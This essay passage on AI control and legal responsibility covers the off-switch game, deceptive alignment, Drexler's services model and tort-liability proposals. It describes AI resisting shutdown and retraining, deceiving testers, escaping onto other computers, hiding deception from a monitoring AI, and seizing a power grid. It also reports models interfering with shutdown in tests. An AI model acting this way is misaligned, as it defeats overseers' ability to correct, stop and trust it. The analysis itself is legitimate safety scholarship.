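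*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) stresses that this argument doesn't assume a survival instinct. The robot may be indifferent to its own existence, but if it chooses the plan most likely to deliver the coffee, it will avoid plans in which someone switches it off on the way.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that evolved creatures have a deep drive to preserve themselves, while programmed systems have only narrow, short-term targets. The point about drives doesn't answer Russell, because his robot has no such drive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also think we can reason about an AI as though it had desires even if it has none, according to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), which is sceptical of their case. For example, saying that a chess program "wants" our queen helps us predict its next move.

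Boudry's point about short-term targets is stronger. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, likewise argues that a system with a limited task has no need to preserve itself, however intelligent it is. A translation program gains nothing by continuing to run after it has translated the page. But a company may also want an agent to run a business for a year, and a shutdown partway through would prevent the agent from finishing that task. In artificial tests, some current language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

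### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine could have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot's only aim is to do what is best for a particular human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once without letting her intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot is considering selling the old furniture in its owner's attic. There is a 60% chance that she would be glad of the space, which is worth +10 to her. There is a 40% chance that the furniture includes her grandmother's writing desk, and losing it would be worth −20. The expected values are:

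- **Act at once:** (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2
- **Switch itself off:** 0
- **Wait for her decision:** (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

Waiting is best because she knows about the desk and will press the switch only if the sale would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a fully rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human. The robot would have a reason to protect itself against being shut down by lightning, because lightning carries no information about the desk.

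The result weakens if the owner makes mistakes. Suppose she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the sale is good or bad. The value of waiting is then

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

If she is wrong one time in ten, waiting is still worth 4.6. If she is wrong more than about 43% of the time, the robot does better by switching itself off, which does no harm.

A confident robot is more dangerous. Suppose it puts the chance that she would welcome the sale at 95%. Acting at once is now worth (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 20) = 8.5. Waiting would be worth 9.5 if she never made mistakes, but 8.45 if she is wrong one time in ten, so the robot has a slight reason to bypass her. If it is certain that she would welcome the sale, acting is worth 10 and waiting 9, and any chance that she will make a mistake makes waiting worth less than acting.

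This fits the general result from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarises them as finding that a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows she is irrational. Similarly, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

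A machine should sometimes ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a superintelligent system might rate everyone's judgment as we rate a toddler's. If it were also certain about what we wanted, but mistaken, we would badly need to be able to switch it off.

Designers can't solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants is useless. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, keeping the robot deferential sacrifices more of its usefulness when it has more actions to choose from, and a superintelligent system would have very many. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what its owner wants only from her decision about the switch. A robot that could find the desk in old family photographs might disable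 the switch, look through the photographs and then decide for itself. Finally, the game assumes that the robot already aims at its owner's good, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

### Changing a system that protects its goals

A driverless taxi doesn't resist an update, but a superintelligent system might. Suppose the holiday-letting company replaces its heating agent with a far more capable system and tells it to keep heating bills as low as possible. After another flood, the company wants to retrain the system to protect the pipes as well. Retraining would raise the bills, so the system would better achieve its current goal by preventing it. Bostrom argues that protecting its current goals would help a system achieve almost any goal.

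Instead of refusing, the system could heat every flat properly whenever the company might be checking, so that nobody saw a need to retrain it. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*. It would remove one of the main reasons for holding makers responsible, which is that they can learn from the first accident and prevent the second. If the system also copied itself to other people's computers, the company couldn't change those copies, just as a developer can't change copies of a model it has published, though the company wouldn't have chosen to publish.

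Drexler would keep development separate from use. A finished translation program, for example, doesn't need to be able to develop AI. People can test a fixed product at length, release it, and use what they learn from every copy to build the next version. This preserves the approval step that Matthias thought learning machines would remove. But it offers less protection against a system that behaves differently during tests than against one that rewrites itself.

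Drexler also thinks that basic AI research could go very fast with little human guidance, as long as people carefully manage the resulting products. This assumes that research stays in the laboratory, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler doubts that anyone needs a single superintelligent agent. AI development consists of many tasks, such as proposing designs, running tests and assessing feedback from users. AI can take over these tasks one at a time, so progress can speed up without any system modifying itself. The products are services that each do a limited job, and one of those jobs is developing new services. Together the services could eventually do almost anything a superintelligent agent could, so there would be little reason to build one.

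His main example is translation. A translation system might know more law, chemistry and history than any human, but its job would still be to turn one text into another. If its makers optimised it for quality and efficiency, it would have no reason to spend effort on anything else.

Dividing the work among specialized services would help us assign responsibility. A hospital might use one service to suggest treatments, another to look for side effects and a third to predict what patients would object to. Doctors would still choose the treatment, and each service's developer would have tested it for its job. The problem of many hands would remain, but investigators would know where to look for the integrator.

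In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but that weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks also don't divide neatly. To write an essay about someone's ideas, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went.

Ngo also expects competition to push people out. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep paying the chief executive. A system that assigned work to all the other services might then have a goal such as maximising shareholder value, which would make it much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo says Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

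Drexler replies that human guidance is often part of what makes a product valuable. This is convincing in architecture, where the client has to say what kind of house she wants, but less so for a trading firm that loses money whenever it waits for a person to decide.

Present language models partly fit both pictures. One general model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, which is closer to what Ngo expected, but companies still often give it separate, limited jobs. Responsibility depends on who assigns those jobs. A manager who assigns them has to answer for how they fit together, but if an AI assigns them, we have to trace responsibility back to whoever put the AI in charge.

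### The case for a difference in degree

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the usual idea of superintelligence. They argue that we should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools. They expect AI to be another such tool, so they would compare a very capable AI with people who use AI, not with people working without it. They accept that AI's capabilities may keep growing, but think we can limit how much power we give it.

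They prefer methods from safety engineering and computer security to having a person approve every action, since that person would either start approving everything without checking or lose out to a less careful competitor. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker halts a system that crosses a set limit. A system should also have access only to what its job requires, and people should be able to reverse its actions where possible. A simple thermostat that turned the heating on below 5°C, whatever the agent had decided, would have saved the bookshop. The thermostat doesn't need to be smarter than the agent, as long as the agent can't disable it.

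Narayanan and Kapoor also think that organisations will trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well with minor ones. If someone sent a robot to buy paperclips as quickly as possible and it robbed the shop, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. Faults are harder to find in a system that hides them, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Testers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help.

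They call catastrophic misalignment, in which a system causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that we could find out through research. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Speculative risks can still be serious, and failing to take the measurements would have been irresponsible.

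Gradual testing works well for catching a robot that robs shops, but less well for catching a system that behaves well because it is wary of being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, a system might persuade its operator not to shut it down. They also leave out military AI and admit that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophe. They describe the outcome they consider most typical and don't claim to know what comes after it.

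### The case for a difference in kind

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A chess program is highly intelligent but only at chess, a chatbot is general but waits for instructions, and a driverless taxi is autonomous but only drives. A system that matched or exceeded the best humans in all three respects could replace people instead of helping them. Its intelligence might let it predict that people would block one of its plans, its generality would give it other plans to try, and its autonomy would let it try them without asking.

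Speed would make the problem worse. Aguirre expects that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. At a hundred times human speed, a system could do 800 hours of human work while its supervisor slept for eight.

Aguirre concludes that a superintelligent system would be "inherently uncontrollable", since we could neither understand nor predict it. But a system can be unpredictable and still be controllable. Few people can predict a chess program's moves, but anyone can unplug the computer. A better argument is that a general system, unlike a chess program, could plan for the possibility of being unplugged.

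A superintelligent system that worked against its operators could look for a way around each new safeguard. Such a failure would differ in kind from those in Tempe and at Hugging Face, even if AI had reached that point through many small improvements. An inattentive operator, a late alarm or poor monitoring can keep people from pressing a stop button in time, but these problems don't adapt when people fix them.

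Whether any system will be like this is uncertain and depends partly on what people choose to build. Aguirre wants them to build powerful tools that don't combine all three properties. Drexler recommends something similar, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. They disagree more about the incentives to combine all three. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour human control because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Aguirre thinks companies and governments are racing to build the dangerous combination and will stop only if the law makes them.

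### Responsibility for the decision to build

Suppose a company releases a superintelligent system that then seizes a country's power grid and cuts off power to its hospitals, and nobody can stop or correct it. The company's managers can still be blamed, even though they had no control over what the system did, because they gave up that control when they released it. If the system escaped during training, they gave up control when they decided to train it. We can blame a drunk driver for a crash he could no longer avoid for the same reason.

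Developers would also struggle to plead ignorance. Aguirre notes that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of extinction. They could be responsible for an attack on the power grid without having foreseen it, because loss of control is the kind of harm they had been warning about. A developer who honestly investigated the risk and had good evidence that it was close to zero would have a better excuse, but merely finding Narayanan and Kapoor's view convenient would not be enough.

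Some developers say that if they didn't build such a system, someone less careful would. This might justify building it if their version were safer and prevented the other from being built. But if several companies race and each gives this excuse, accepting it from all of them would mean that nobody was responsible for the race. Officials who could have forbidden the system but let a company build it would also be accountable for that decision.

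An uncontrollable system would therefore not necessarily leave a responsibility gap. Matthias's elevator company could say it could not have foreseen one long wait, but these managers would have knowingly released something that no one could stop. Sparrow's argument would be harder to dismiss, however, because a system with its own goals would resemble his robot bomber more than any present machine does. The managers would be to blame for releasing the system, but it would be less clear that anyone was to blame for each thing it then chose to do.

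Intelligence alone wouldn't let us punish the system instead of a person. Sparrow held that punishment requires the capacity to suffer, and a system could understand every argument against murder without being able to suffer. Philosophers who base blame on the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them might still find such a system blameworthy. But if people couldn't switch it off, they probably couldn't fine it or lock it up either.

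Blame after a catastrophe would do little for the victims, and there might be few people left to assign it. The duty to prevent harm, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility, therefore becomes more important. The law usually encourages people to take that duty seriously by holding them liable when they fail, but this stops working when the harm is large enough.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

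The legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out in the magazine Noema that if an AI killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance. Additional deaths would cost the company nothing. A worse disaster might leave no working courts in which to sue. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, agree that liability can't give a company proper incentives to avoid harm greater than the company's worth.

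Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives an example that shows how badly the incentives can fail. A developer with assets of $5 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and it can choose between three safety programmes. Under strict liability, the most it can lose is its $5 billion. Its expected costs and society's are as follows:

| Programme | Price | Risk of catastrophe | Price plus company's expected loss | Price plus society's expected loss |
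|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The basic programme is cheapest for the company and by far the worst for everyone else.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would work better here, because a company that takes reasonable care can escape liability. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the company would pay $50 million for it and owe nothing after a catastrophe, which is better than the $60 million it would expect to pay with the basic programme. But moving from the advanced programme to the comprehensive one costs another $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm, so the Learned Hand test requires the comprehensive one. A company that expected a court to apply this test strictly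 would have to spend $200 million to be safe from liability, so it would choose the basic programme again.

Negligence is therefore an improvement only if the company expects some credit even when it falls short of what the test demands. Ramakrishnan doesn't think liability is enough either, partly because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The article calls for government bodies or independent experts to check developers' precautions beforehand.

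Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and protect the makers of more limited systems from it. The threat of strict liability has the weakness shown in the table, but the protection could still influence companies because it would lower their costs for ordinary accidents they can afford to pay for.

### Paying for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the harm could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company took.

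In Weil's example, a company puts an AI in charge of a trial of a risky drug. The AI can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors and from another AI that monitors it. A hundred participants become seriously ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying a system like this carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

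0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to award many times the compensation. Here the punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks that state courts or legislatures could change these rules. The payment would then be more like a price for taking a risk than a punishment, and a company could owe $2 billion without being at fault.

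Trout (2024) doubts in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the proposal would work, because it would require a major change to the law and because it may be hard to tell which small harms are signs of a catastrophic risk. Different juries could also reach very different estimates of that risk, so a company might decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk has to estimate the risk somehow, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed.

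A more serious difficulty is that a near miss may never happen. Suppose a system carries the 0.2% risk of catastrophe but has only a one in ten chance of first causing a smaller harm that reveals the risk. The company would expect to pay 0.1 × $2 billion = $200 million for a risk valued at $2 billion. A court could correct this by multiplying the damages by ten, but $20 billion might bankrupt the company. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the method fails if such warnings are unlikely. He adds that developers could move to countries with weaker rules, and that liability has little influence on governments.

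Companies could also learn to prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and wants damages to depend on how closely the small harm is connected to the large risk. A deceptively aligned system would be the hardest case, because it would avoid near misses on its own until people could no longer stop it.

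Weil would also require developers to buy more insurance as their systems become more dangerous, so that they start paying when they deploy a system. Trout prefers a compulsory government scheme in which developers pay a risk-based fee for each large training run. For a run with a 0.2% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm, the fee would be $2 billion. A regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks. The scheme would reward answers that prove more common than the other experts predicted, so each expert does best by answering honestly if most of the others do. Because a developer gains by understating its own risk, the scheme could ignore that developer's answer when setting its fee.

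*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public to cover losses while companies keep the profits. The fees in the US scheme for nuclear power depended on a plant's maximum output, so they did little to reward careful operation. Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

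Risk-based fees would improve on the nuclear ones, and they don't depend on a near miss. No government could compensate the victims of human extinction, but developers would pay the fee before training began, so it would still give them a reason to reduce the risk. However, the size of the fee would depend heavily on the survey of experts. If the experts put the risk at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the fee would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and years without a catastrophe would do little to show which estimate was right.
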